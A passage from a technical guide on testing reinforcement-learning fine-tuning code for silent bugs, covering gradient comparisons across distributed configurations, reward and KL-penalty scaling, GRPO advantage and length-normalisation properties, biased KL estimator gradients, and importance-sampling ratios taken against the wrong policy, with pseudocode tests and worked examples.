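There are at most 96 combinations of four ZeRO stages, offloading on or off, three micro-batch sizes, two levels of precision and one or two GPUs, and some of them are invalid. With a tiny model, it is feasible to test all the valid ones. Changing one setting at a time from a standard configuration would take fewer runs, but it would find a bug that occurs only when three settings are combined only if the standard configuration already has two of them.

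### Comparing gradients instead of updates

It might seem simpler to compare the weights after one update. The trouble is that most language model training uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. On the first step, Adam changes a weight by

learning rate × g / (|g| + ε)

where g is the gradient and ε is a tiny constant, typically 10⁻⁸. If the code halves every gradient, the numerator and the denominator shrink together and the update hardly changes. A test that compares updates would pass.

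The cancellation weakens when gradients are very small. DeepSpeed's *Fix bf16 gradient norm divergence with ZeRO stage 0* describes a bug that divided gradients by 65,536. A gradient of 0.01 becomes about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, and Adam's first update is still 94% of the correct size. But a gradient of 0.0001 falls below ε, and its update shrinks to 13%. Gradient clipping, which shortens gradients above a set length, also stops working when all of them are far too small. The damage from a scale error may therefore depend on the size of a run's gradients and whether it relies on clipping.

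Adam doesn't hide errors that change the gradient's direction, such as dropping micro-batches. When DeepSpeed's developers measured the bug that kept only the last gradient, weights trained with Adam differed from the reference by up to 0.002. This is twice the learning rate, the difference expected when a weight takes a full step in the wrong direction. After the fix, the difference was about 7 × 10⁻⁹.

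Engineers also need to choose where to read the gradient. In the original DeepSpeed bug, the gradients on the GPU were correct and only the CPU's copy was wrong, so a test that read the GPU gradients would have missed the error. Where the framework allows it, the test can replace Adam with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 1. Each weight then changes by exactly the negative of the gradient that the optimiser used.

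### Another framework as the reference

Batch splitting only compares the code's results with one another, so it cannot detect a constant factor such as the division by 65,536. Detecting one requires a reference result from a different setting or from different code.

Limozin and colleagues compared their repaired optimiser with DeepSpeed's version without offloading and with verl, and found that the losses and gradient sizes matched. They recommend checking results across independently written frameworks, which works only if the frameworks do not share the error. OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl all took the mean of means, and verl fixed it only in November 2025. Before then, a comparison between any two of them could have shown close agreement on the wrong loss.

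A simple reference implementation written for the test is less likely to share such errors. *TTrace* (2025) compares each intermediate value from distributed training with its counterpart from a single-device version of a small model, which also helps locate the fault. *TTrace* also warns that a program with a silent bug may have loss and gradient-size curves much like those of a correct program.

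*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader system that Amazon uses. For one training step, the system compares the framework's gradients with those of a separate reference implementation, which runs in full precision on a CPU and processes each document alone. The comparison fails if the relative difference is more than four times the noise, which the system measures by running the same configuration twice and by testing how much lower precision changes the reference's results. A separate check recomputes the average loss over tokens and the optimiser's update.

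In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, across three frameworks and five models. Its gradient comparison mostly changes one setting at a time and tests a few combinations, so it could miss a fault that appears only under an unusual combination. It also can't detect a bug in the reference code when the framework runs the same code.

### Scaling the reward and the penalty

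Supervised fine-tuning has one loss, whereas RLHF balances a reward against a KL penalty, so the scale of one term relative to the other matters too. Multiplying both the reward r and the coefficient β by 10 multiplies the whole objective by 10 but doesn't change the policy that maximises it, which is proportional to ρ · exp(r/β). In the two-response training run from the previous section, response A should end with a probability of 0.88 whether the rewards are 1 and 0 with β at 0.5, or 10 and 0 with β at 5, though plain gradient descent needs a learning rate one tenth as large in the second case. If the rewards grow tenfold but β stays at 0.5, the probability should approach 1.

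This relation can expose a constant that does not scale with everything else, such as a limit on the reward or a fixed deduction for bad formatting. It cannot detect code that halves β by mistake, because half of 5 is still ten times half of 0.5. A test that checks for the actual value, 0.88, catches that error. Types that track units of measure could rule out some mismatches between the terms before the code runs.

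GRPO changes the relation. It subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying all rewards by 10 has no effect on the advantages. The KL penalty sits outside this calculation, in the loss. Multiplying both r and β by 10 therefore makes the penalty ten times as strong, with nothing to offset it. If the code instead subtracts the penalty from the reward before dividing, the original relation holds again. A test has to allow for the arrangement in use:

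| Arrangement | Multiply r by 10 | Multiply r and β by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No division by standard deviation | optimum changes | optimum stays the same |
| Division, penalty in the loss (GRPO) | no effect | penalty becomes ten times stronger |
| Penalty in the reward, then division | balance changes | no effect |

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that, for large groups, the division turns the reward term into the expected reward divided by σ, the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. Apart from GRPO's particular estimate of the KL divergence, this is like multiplying β by σ, so a fixed β does not fix the tradeoff between reward and KL. If a verifier gives 1 or 0 and the model is right half the time, σ is 0.5. If the model is right once in a hundred attempts, σ is about 0.1, so the penalty is effectively about five times weaker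 on the harder problem.

The division can also hide a wrong balance between several rewards. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes training that adds yes-or-no scores for meeting set criteria to the unbounded output of a reward model. If the reward model's output varies over a range of 10 and the criteria scores over a range of 1, the reward model's output will usually determine which response gets the higher total. Rescaling the total still has no effect, so the scale relation passes. To detect the imbalance, the test must specify how the rewards may trade off, for example that no difference in style may outweigh a wrong answer. The Quark developers put the rewards on a common scale before adding them, using statistics they collect once before GRPO training starts.

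### What advantages should satisfy

The function that computes advantages is small and easy to test. For GRPO, three relations cover most of what it should do:

```
for random rewards r in one group, not all equal, and random k, c > 0:
    A = advantages(r)
    assert advantages(r + k) ≈ A        # shift
    assert advantages(c * r) ≈ A        # scale
    assert A[position of highest r] > 0 # sign
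```

The shift relation should change the rewards for one prompt at a time, in a batch that contains other prompts. If the code subtracts the mean of the whole batch instead of the mean for each prompt, adding k to every reward still leaves the advantages unchanged, and the test passes. Adding k to the rewards for only one prompt changes the advantages, so the test fails and exposes the error.

Without division by the standard deviation, the scale relation becomes advantages(c · r) = c · A, so the mark a verifier gives a wrong answer can affect the size of the advantages. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, while *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 and 0. The two schemes give identical advantages with the division, but *DAPO*'s are twice as large without it.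 Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a popular implementation, warns that turning the division off makes the size of updates depend on the raw reward scale.

The sign relation is an anchored check, so it can catch a flipped sign. Code with that error would still satisfy the weaker requirement that negating all the rewards negates all the advantages.

The advantages of a pair are always +1 and −1 after the division, so a test on pairs alone would miss most errors in the standard deviation. The generator should therefore produce larger groups. It should also avoid extremely small rewards, because many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero, and that constant breaks exact scale invariance.

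### Length normalisation as a design choice

Sometimes a relation fails because of a deliberate design choice. The original GRPO formula averages the loss over the tokens of each response and then over responses. If the 2 tokens and the 8 tokens in the earlier example are two separate responses, this gives 1.5, which is correct for GRPO as written but is also the value OpenRLHF's bug produces. The batch-splitting relation still distinguishes the two cases, because correct GRPO code gives 1.5 however the responses are divided, while the buggy code gives 1.8 for some splits and 1.5 for others.

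Liu and colleagues argue that the GRPO formula itself is biased because it divides by answer length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, the penalty on each token is ten times smaller in the longer answer. The division therefore favours long answers when the model is wrong and short ones when it is right. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead and also drops the division by the standard deviation. In their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO.

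DAPO divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens in all the responses. Its developers found that averaging the loss within each response first made it harder to learn from good long answers and failed to penalise long stretches of gibberish or repetition.

Each method satisfies a different set of relations:

| Relation | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses of any length have equal total weight | pass | fail | fail |
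| Tokens with equal advantages have equal weight | fail | pass | pass |
| Lengthening one response leaves the token weights in others unchanged | pass | fail | pass |

None of these is a rule that every implementation must follow. *HISPO* (2026) notes that DAPO's rule gives longer responses more influence on the gradient, which may or may not be desirable. The experiments don't settle the matter either. In DAPO's own results, switching to the token-level loss raised the score on a mathematics competition only from 41 to 42, although the developers also report more stable training. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that the token-level loss consistently made responses longer without necessarily making them more accurate. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model for 80 steps and found that Dr.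 GRPO beat the standard method by 0.003 and 0.018 in accuracy on two seeds, which is about the size of the difference between the seeds.

Dividing by the standard deviation raises a similar question, because it gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), with large groups GRPO maximises 2 arcsin(√p) instead of p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. Someone might reasonably choose that objective.

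Whether dividing by response length is a bug depends on the algorithm's written formula. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula does not include this division, and found that all five divided by response length anyway. A test derived from the formula would have caught the error. GRPO's formula includes the division, so if GRPO code failed the same test, the failure would only reflect a disagreement about what the objective should be.

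Hugging Face's trainer now offers all three methods as options, so a test suite can check each one against its expected relations and fail only when the code departs from the option the user selected. Even batch splitting needs an exception for the option called "bnpo". Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* says this option divides by the number of tokens in the local batch, and warns that results can vary with the local batch size.

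## KL penalties whose gradient is not the gradient of the KL divergence

A KL penalty with the right sign and weight can still push the policy in the wrong direction. Training code estimates the KL divergence from sampled responses, but the optimiser uses only the gradient of the loss, and an unbiased estimate of the divergence can have a gradient that is wrong on average. Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that this happens in common implementations. They list Hugging Face's TRL library among the projects that may be affected, and the published pseudocode for GRPO describes the same method.

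### Two estimators and two places to put them

The simplest estimate, K1, is the log-ratio of the sampled text, log(π/ρ). K3 adds a second part:

K3 = log(π/ρ) + ρ/π − 1

The ratio ρ/π averages 1 over the policy's own samples, so the added part averages zero and K3 has the same average as K1. Schulman (2020) described such estimators in *Approximating KL Divergence* as ways to approximate the divergence's value from samples. K3 is never negative and usually varies less than K1. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives these as the reasons GRPO uses it.

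The code can put either estimate in the reward or in the loss. In the reward, the estimate is a plain number, so it affects training only through the advantage. In the loss, the software differentiates the estimate directly by applying the chain rule to each operation in the program (automatic differentiation). According to Shah and colleagues, verl and SkyRL have separate settings for the estimator and its placement, so a user can get any of the four combinations by editing a configuration file.

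### Why each placement gives half of the gradient

The quantity that the designers want to reduce is an average over responses y:

E[K] = Σ π(y) K(y)

When the weights change, K(y) changes, and so does π(y), the frequency with which each response comes up. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

∇E[K] = Σ π(y) ∇K(y) + Σ K(y) ∇π(y) = E[∇K] + E[K ∇log π]

The code samples the responses before it computes the loss, so automatic differentiation treats them as fixed data and does not account for how a change in the policy would change them. An estimate in the loss therefore contributes only the first term, while an estimate in the reward contributes only the second, because it is a constant that multiplies ∇log π.

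For K1, the first term is the average of ∇log π, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. K1 therefore gives the whole gradient when placed in the reward and only noise when placed in the loss. For K3, neither term is zero in general, so K3 has to be in both places to give the correct gradient.

### An example with two tokens

Suppose the policy chooses token A with probability 0.8 and token B with probability 0.2, and the reference policy chooses each with probability 0.5. The network sets the policy's probabilities through one number, the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds of A, so raising it makes A more likely. The derivatives below are with respect to the logit.

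| | Token A | Token B | Average over the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| K3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |
| Derivative of log π | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Derivative of K3 | 0.075 | 1.2 | 0.300 |

The true divergence is 0.193, and both estimators give this value. Its true derivative is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.470 + 0.916) = 0.222. With K3 in the reward, the code instead computes the average of each token's K3 times the derivative of that token's log π, which is 0.8 × 0.095 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.584 × 0.8 = −0.078. The next table shows all four configurations. Its last column gives the final probability of A in the two-response training run used earlier to check for flipped signs, with rewards of 1 and 0 and β at 0.5.

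| Configuration | Average value | Average gradient | Final probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0.88 |
| K1 in reward | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0.88 |
| K1 in loss | 0.193 | 0 | above 0.99 |
| K3 in loss | 0.193 | 0.300 | 0.81 |
| K3 in reward | 0.193 | −0.078 | above 0.99 |

A positive gradient is correct here, because the optimiser then lowers the logit and brings the policy back towards 50%. K3 in the reward does the opposite. The penalty is 0.584 for token B and only 0.095 for A, so B becomes even rarer, although the policy already produces it too rarely. With other probabilities, the gradient can have the right sign but be too small. If the policy produces A half the time and the reference policy produces it 90% of the time, K3 in the reward gives −0.149, where the true gradient is −0.549.

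K3 in the loss does pull the policy towards the reference policy. Tang and Munos show that its average gradient is that of KL(ρ ‖ π), the divergence with its two arguments swapped. (Papers disagree about which of the two is the "reverse" KL, so a test's name should spell out the order.) Near the reference policy, the two gradients are almost the same, both about 0.010 when A has probability 0.51. At 0.99, the true gradient is 0.045 and K3 in the loss gives 0.49, more than ten times as much. Both penalties are smallest when the policy equals the reference policy, but they lead to different policies when traded off against a reward, as the values 0.88 and 0.81 in the last column of the table show.

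### Testing the gradient

A test of the estimator's value would pass every row of this table. The property that separates them is that the average gradient of the coded penalty equals the gradient of the exact KL divergence. With a handful of tokens, a test can compute both sides without sampling:

```
for random logits of a policy pi and a reference ref, 2 to 6 tokens:
    exact = gradient of ( sum over y of pi(y) * log(pi(y) / ref(y)) )
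    coded = sum over y of
                constant(pi(y)) * gradient of penalty_loss(y)
    assert norm(coded - exact) <= 1e-6
```

Here `penalty_loss(y)` is the production code's loss for one sampled token y, with the task reward set to 0, β set to 1, and no baseline or division by the standard deviation. The arithmetic should use double precision.

The word `constant` makes the software treat π(y) as a fixed weight, as sampling does. If the tester leaves it out and differentiates the whole sum, the software also differentiates π(y) and supplies the missing term. K1 in the loss and K3 in the loss then both give 0.222, so the faulty code passes the test.

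The policy and the reference policy also have to differ, because when they are equal every configuration has an average gradient of zero. Tang and Munos made them differ by adding random noise to the reference policy's logits to get the policy's logits. They used 100 possible outputs and compared sampled gradients with the exact one. As they drew more samples, the error of the correct estimators kept falling, while the error of the incorrect ones levelled off. A tester can look for the same pattern when the code is too entangled with its sampler to enumerate the outputs, though this takes many more runs.

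A metamorphic relation can also catch this error without the exact gradient. Since ρ/π − 1 averages zero, multiplying that term in K3 by any number λ leaves K3's average value unchanged, so the average gradient should not change either, but it does when K3 is in the loss. In the two-token example, the gradient is 0 when λ is 0 (which turns K3 into K1), 0.300 when λ is 1 and 0.600 when λ is 2. The relation shows that something is wrong but does not give the correct gradient, which is none of these three values.

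A test of the penalty's average value can also reject a penalty whose gradient is correct. K2, another of Schulman's estimators, is half the square of the log-ratio. In the example, K2 averages 0.172 while the KL divergence is 0.193, but its gradient in the loss is 0.222, exactly the gradient of the KL divergence. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) chose K2 partly for its correct gradient and partly because the ratio in K3 can become extremely large.

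### Why a finite-difference check passes

Engineers often test gradient code with finite differences. They raise a weight slightly, recompute the loss, divide the change in the loss by the change in the weight, and compare the result with the gradient from automatic differentiation. This catches mistakes in hand-written derivatives, but it would not detect the error here.

Suppose a batch contains eight samples of A and two of B, with K3 in the loss. Raising the logit by 0.01 increases the loss on the same ten samples by about 0.0030. This gives a slope of 0.30, which matches the 0.300 from automatic differentiation. The software differentiates the coded loss correctly, even though that loss is the wrong function to differentiate.

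The check works if the tester recomputes the exact divergence instead, with the new probabilities as weights. The same change of 0.01 then raises the divergence by about 0.0022, a slope of 0.22, which doesn't match the code's gradient.

### Responses longer than one token

One-token tests miss another fault, which is differentiating each token's KL separately. In a longer sequence, the first token affects which tokens come later and therefore how much KL penalty they incur. Separate differentiation leaves this effect out of the gradient.

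Suppose the first token is the earlier choice between A and B. After A, the policy makes the same choice again, picking A with probability 0.8 against the reference policy's 0.5. After B, the policy matches the reference policy, so the second token adds nothing to the KL. Choosing A first therefore adds 0.193 to the KL at the second token. The true gradient for the first choice is 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.193 = 0.253, but a token-by-token penalty gives 0.222 even if its gradient for each single token is exact. A test can catch this error only if it uses at least two tokens and the second depends on the first, because the missing term is zero when the tokens are independent.

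Shah and colleagues tested the estimators on binary sequences that have this property, because the probability that the next symbol is 1 depends on how many 1s have appeared so far. In 200 trials of 1,000 sampled sequences each, the gradient from K1 in the reward had little bias. The other three configurations were clearly biased, and K3 in the reward was the most biased.

However, K1 in the reward is exact only if the penalty reaches the policy unchanged, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would rescale it. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes the advantages from the unpenalized reward, then subtracts from each token's advantage β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. In the two-token example, this sum would include the extra 0.193.

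### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues also trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every value of β. K1 in the loss should act like no penalty, and some runs matched this. Others became unstable, including Llama at every β except 0.1, possibly because the term still adds noise. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss.

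K1 in the reward gave better models than K3 in the loss. With β at 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%, respectively. In a separate comparison, using either estimator in both the reward and the loss, which also gives the right gradient, again beat K3 in the loss.

These differences may come partly from the strength of the penalty, not only from having the correct gradient. Once the policy has moved far away, K3 in the loss penalizes it much more strongly than the true KL does at the same β, as the gradients at 0.99 show. Lower values of β gave higher scores in the same experiments, and training with no penalty did best in another experiment, on predicting the inputs and outputs of code.

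Tang and Munos compared reward at equal KL divergence, which avoids some of this problem. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, K3 in the loss and a correct token-level gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and divergence. They attribute this to the policy staying close to the reference policy. They then tested a case where the two started far apart, training the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence between them. Training with K3 in the loss made little progress. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, and gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced it faster.

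### One ratio for a whole response in TRL

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a fix for K3 in the loss, which multiplies each token's K3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. (Using the wrong policy in the denominator is a separate source of errors.) If the two policies are the same, the ratio is 1 and the loss has the same value as before. But the numerator depends on the weights, so automatic differentiation now also produces the missing term, K3 × ∇log π. In the two-token example, the gradient becomes 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222.

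TRL offers this repair as the option `use_bias_correction_kl`, described in Hugging Face's *Paper Index*. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports a bug in it. TRL can compute a separate ratio for each token or one average ratio for the whole response. When a user chose the average, the code also used it in the KL correction, where DeepSeek's formula needs a ratio for each token. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with DeepSeek's specification, and TRL's pull request 6594 fixes it. Bajaj writes the ratio with the reference policy in the denominator, but DeepSeek's formula has the sampling policy there.

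When the sampling policy and the current policy are the same, both kinds of ratio are 1, so the bug changes the gradient but not the loss. For two independent tokens like the one in the example, governed by the same logit, the correct total gradient is 0.444 and the buggy code gives 0.522. Averaging over T tokens divides each token's correction by T, so the buggy code's gradient per token is 0.300 − 0.078/T. On a response of a thousand tokens, the correction is nearly zero and the code behaves like ordinary K3 in the loss.

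Bajaj says, without giving measurements, that the loss and reward curves of affected runs looked normal, and argues that no measurement made during training could have revealed the bug without a comparison against the specification. The enumeration test makes this comparison using only the definition of the KL divergence. To catch the bug, it would have to cover at least two tokens, because the average of one ratio is the ratio itself. It would also have to switch on the correction, use the ratio for whole responses and set β above zero. The example configuration for whole-response ratios in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets β to 0, so the faulty line would have had no effect in a test that copied it.

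Comparing frameworks made matters worse in this case. The GPU library Liger has its own version of TRL's loss, which used a ratio for each token, as in DeepSeek's formula. In a pull request that was open in April 2026, a developer treated the per-token ratio as the error and changed it to match TRL. According to the pull request, an existing test had not shown any difference because its reference code used the same ratio as the code under test. The developer extended the tests to cover whole-response ratios but took the new expected values from TRL's behaviour, so the tests would now pass only if Liger reproduced TRL's bug.

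### Bug or deliberate regulariser

Putting K3 in the loss can be defended. It trained stably in every synchronous run that Shah and colleagues report, and in asynchronous runs, where the samples come from older versions of the policy, it prevented instability that appeared without a penalty. The divergence with its arguments swapped, KL(ρ ‖ π), also grows without limit as the policy stops writing something that the reference policy would write, so it discourages the policy from narrowing its range. Shah and colleagues did find that policies trained with K3 in the loss kept a higher entropy, meaning more varied choices, than those trained with K1 in the reward, and someone might reasonably want that variety.

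Tang and Munos nevertheless call it a bug. The pull towards the reference policy comes entirely from the ρ/π part of K3, which was meant to reduce the variance of the KL estimate. An engineer who knew only that purpose could treat this part as optional and remove it or scale it down, which would switch off or weaken the penalty without changing β. In a note on using these estimators as losses, Kezhao Liu similarly suggests that developers may have followed principles for estimating a value and overlooked that optimisation requires a useful gradient.

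The gradient test can show only that the code departs from a stated objective, not whether the swapped penalty does any harm. Its result therefore depends on which objective the code is tested against. Hugging Face writes GRPO's objective with the divergence of the policy from the reference policy, KL(π ‖ ρ), and using K3 in the loss does not produce the gradient of that divergence. But if a team treats K3 as part of the stated objective, the code implements that objective correctly, and the mismatch is between the objective and what its designers intended.

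A team that prefers the swapped penalty can document that choice and change the test's `exact` line to use KL(ρ ‖ π). K3 in the loss then passes the one-token test, with 0.300 on both sides. For longer responses, the code adds up the swapped divergence at each token over beginnings written by the policy, whereas the swapped divergence between whole responses would need beginnings written by the reference policy. As Tang and Munos point out, the result is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. The test should therefore compute its expected value by holding the sampled beginnings fixed and adding up the exact gradient of KL(ρ ‖ π) for the next token after each one.

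## A probability ratio taken against the wrong policy

DeepSeek's repair of the KL penalty uses the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. The same ratio appears in the main term of most reinforcement learning losses. If the code puts the wrong policy in the denominator, the ratio can equal 1 for every token, and training then treats old samples as if they had just been sampled from the current policy.

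### What the ratio corrects

Training systems usually keep two copies of the policy. The sampler writes the responses, and the learner is the copy whose weights the optimiser changes. Many systems save time by letting the sampler run on weights that are several updates old. The gradient should be an average over what the learner would write, but the responses arrive in the sampler's proportions. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each token by

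r = π(token) / q(token)

where π is the learner's probability and q is the sampler's. Suppose the sampler chooses tokens A and B half the time each, and the learner has since moved to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. With these weights, a batch containing equal numbers of A and B counts as if 80% of it were A.

PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO takes its loss, also clips the ratio. For each token it maximises

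min( r × advantage, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage )

where clip replaces a value outside the range with the nearer limit. If A has a positive advantage, its ratio of 1.6 is over the limit, so the minimum is the constant 1.2 × advantage and its gradient is zero. The learner has already made A much more likely and gets no further push. The same happens to B if its advantage is negative, because 0.4 is below 0.8. Frameworks log the share of tokens affected in this way as the clip fraction.

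A ratio of 1 still has a gradient, as in DeepSeek's repair, so the learner keeps updating, but nothing corrects for the age of the samples.

### A clip that never acted

*Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) describes such a fault in a comparison of methods for training on old samples. Pan compared SAN, a new method that doesn't use the sampler's probabilities, with standard corrections. Pan used verl to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and made the samples old by copying the learner's weights to the sampler only once every 64 or 96 updates.

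In verl, the denominator can use the probabilities that the sampler recorded, or the learner can recompute them at the start of each update. In Pan's runs, the learner recomputed them and took one optimiser step per batch, so it calculated the numerator and the denominator with the same weights, and the ratio was 1 for every token.

The clip fraction was zero on every update in all 21 baseline runs with a lagged sampler. In the runs that refreshed the sampler every 96 updates, the KL divergence from sampler to learner reached 7 to 9 nats per token. At 7 nats, the learner gives a typical sampled token about a thousandth of the probability the sampler gave it.

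Pan then ran truncated importance sampling, which multiplies the loss by the recomputed probability divided by the sampler's, with a cap of 2. The table shows the final accuracy for three orderings of the training data:

| Sampler refresh | Ratio | Default order | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 96 updates | uncorrected | .114 | .280 | .099 |
| Every 96 updates | corrected | .764 | .781 | .785 |
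| Every 64 updates | uncorrected | .743 | .778 | .777 |
| Every 64 updates | corrected | .763 | .785 | .808 |

The uncorrected runs with a refresh every 96 updates peaked at 73 to 74% and then collapsed. Those with a refresh every 64 ended at most about three points below the corrected runs, so accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the fault. The correction also removed the new method's apparent advantage at the 96-update interval, where a variant of SAN scored 77.3%, 75.2% and 77.2%. The runs lasted only 100 updates and used one small model, but the ratio would equal 1 at any scale.

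Li warns in *Rollout Correction*, part of verl's documentation, that many implementations wrongly assume the recomputed policy generated the data. Recomputing is legitimate if a separate weight corrects for the difference between the sampler and the recomputed policy, as in truncated importance sampling. The loss function in Pan's runs followed its settings, but those settings did not specify the baseline Pan meant to run. A unit test of that function would have passed, so a test of the ratio has to use the full configuration of each run.

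A clip fraction of zero can suggest this error but doesn't reliably detect it. Correct code also gives zero when the sampler is up to date and each batch gets one step. Faulty code can give a positive number when each batch gets several steps, because the learner moves away from its recomputed probabilities after the first. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO with recomputed probabilities, four updates per batch and a frozen sampler. Clipping limited only how far the learner moved within each batch. After 40 steps, the learner's KL divergence from a model trained on fresh samples was 699 times the divergence between two such models, compared with 534 times without clipping.

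### Staying at 1 and moving away from it

The probability ratio should be 1, within numerical error, if the sampler and the learner have identical weights. It must move away from 1 if someone deliberately changes the learner's weights after sampling.

```
for random weights W of a tiny model:
    tokens, q = sample(weights = W)     # q: recorded probabilities

    r = ratio_in_loss(tokens, q, learner = W)
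    assert mean(|log r|) <= tolerance          # equality check

    V = W + large random change
    r = ratio_in_loss(tokens, q, learner = V)
    assert mean(|log r|) > 10 * tolerance      # movement check
```

`ratio_in_loss` runs the production code from the recorded batch to the loss, including any step that recomputes probabilities. For truncated importance sampling, it should return the PPO ratio multiplied by the separate weight, because the PPO ratio alone is still 1.

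The next table applies the checks to the example with tokens A and B. Its last column averages the ratio over the sampler's choices.

| Denominator | Identical weights | Learner moved to 0.8 and 0.2 | Average after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler's probability (correct) | 1 and 1 | 1.6 and 0.4 | 1 |
| Learner's recomputed probability | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Correct ratio turned upside down | 1 and 1 | 0.625 and 2.5 | 1.56 |

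Pan's code would have passed the equality check on every random input, because its ratio is always 1. It would also have passed a check on the average ratio. swift's *training inference mismatch*, the documentation of another framework, gives 1.0 as the ideal average weight, and the faulty ratio has exactly that average. The code would have failed only the movement check. The upside-down ratio passes that check, so a test on a toy policy should also compare the results with 1.6 and 0.4.

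The test must change the weights before the learner recomputes its probabilities. If the test changes the weights afterwards, the faulty code divides the new probabilities by the old ones, so the ratio moves and the movement check passes.

An engineer can discover such mistakes by running a new test on code that is known to be wrong. Here, that means replacing the sampler's recorded probabilities with the learner's recomputed ones and confirming that the test fails. If it still passes, then passing on the real code is no evidence against this fault. Mutation testing repeats this check with many planted bugs. A logged statistic also needs checking on a case where the expected result is known. Given token A with a ratio of 1.6 and a positive advantage, the clip fraction should be above zero.

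Alarms on a live run are less specific. Li's documentation includes a sample health check that warns when the KL divergence between sampler and learner exceeds 0.1 nats, and Pan's runs went at least 70 times over that limit. But the corrected runs would probably have set off the alarm too, because their sampler was also up to 96 updates old, and the check detects old samples whether or not the loss corrects for them.

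### How much numerical error to allow

The equality check would need almost no tolerance if the sampler and the learner ran the same program. But most systems generate text with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and compute gradients with separate training software. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) loaded the same weights into vLLM and the training backend FSDP and found that for some tokens one gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. They also found that vLLM did not return the adjusted probabilities it had sampled from, which adds to the gap.

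*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem mainly to rounding. In BF16, the usual 16-bit number format for training, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. The two engines add numbers in different orders, so they round differently, and their results diverge over many operations. In FP16, an older format with a smaller range, the next number above 1 is about 1.001. Switching to FP16 greatly reduced the difference between the engines' results.

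The error is small on average but can be much larger for individual tokens. Li and colleagues measured an average of less than 0.001 nats per token with a BF16 sampler and about 0.02 with an 8-bit sampler. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the largest difference in log-probability within a batch was close to 1 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2.7 or 0.37. A per-token tolerance wide enough for such outliers would also accept the example's ratios of 1.6 and 0.4 as numerical error. The test should therefore limit the average error and, separately, the share of outliers.

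A fixed tolerance on the ratio is also uneven across tokens. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the identity

r − 1 = (1 − p)(eᵈ − 1)

where p is the training engine's probability and d is the difference between the two engines' log-odds for the token. If d is 0.1, the ratio is 1.001 for a token with probability 0.99 but 1.095 for one with probability 0.1. Yu and colleagues found that the spread of d changed by less than a factor of two across confidence levels, so a tolerance on d treats tokens more evenly. It can't cover tokens whose stored probability rounds to 1, because their log-odds are infinite.

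Tests need a separate tolerance for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks process a token, and Yu and colleagues found far more extreme values of d in such a model than in an ordinary one.

The movement check must also change the weights enough that the effect can be distinguished from numerical error. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the effect of old weights was distinguishable from the 8-bit sampler's error by the fifth update. A test that changed the weights by only one small update might fail correct code.

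One way to avoid the problem is to split the test. Li and colleagues compute a third probability, using the training engine with the sampler's weights:

log(π / q) = log(π / π_old) + log(π_old / q)

With identical weights, the first part should be zero to within a very tight tolerance, and the second measures only the difference between the engines. Another way is to make the engines agree to the last bit, so that the tolerance can be zero. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) reports nearly eliminating the gap on a 35-billion-parameter model, though each training step takes 25% longer.

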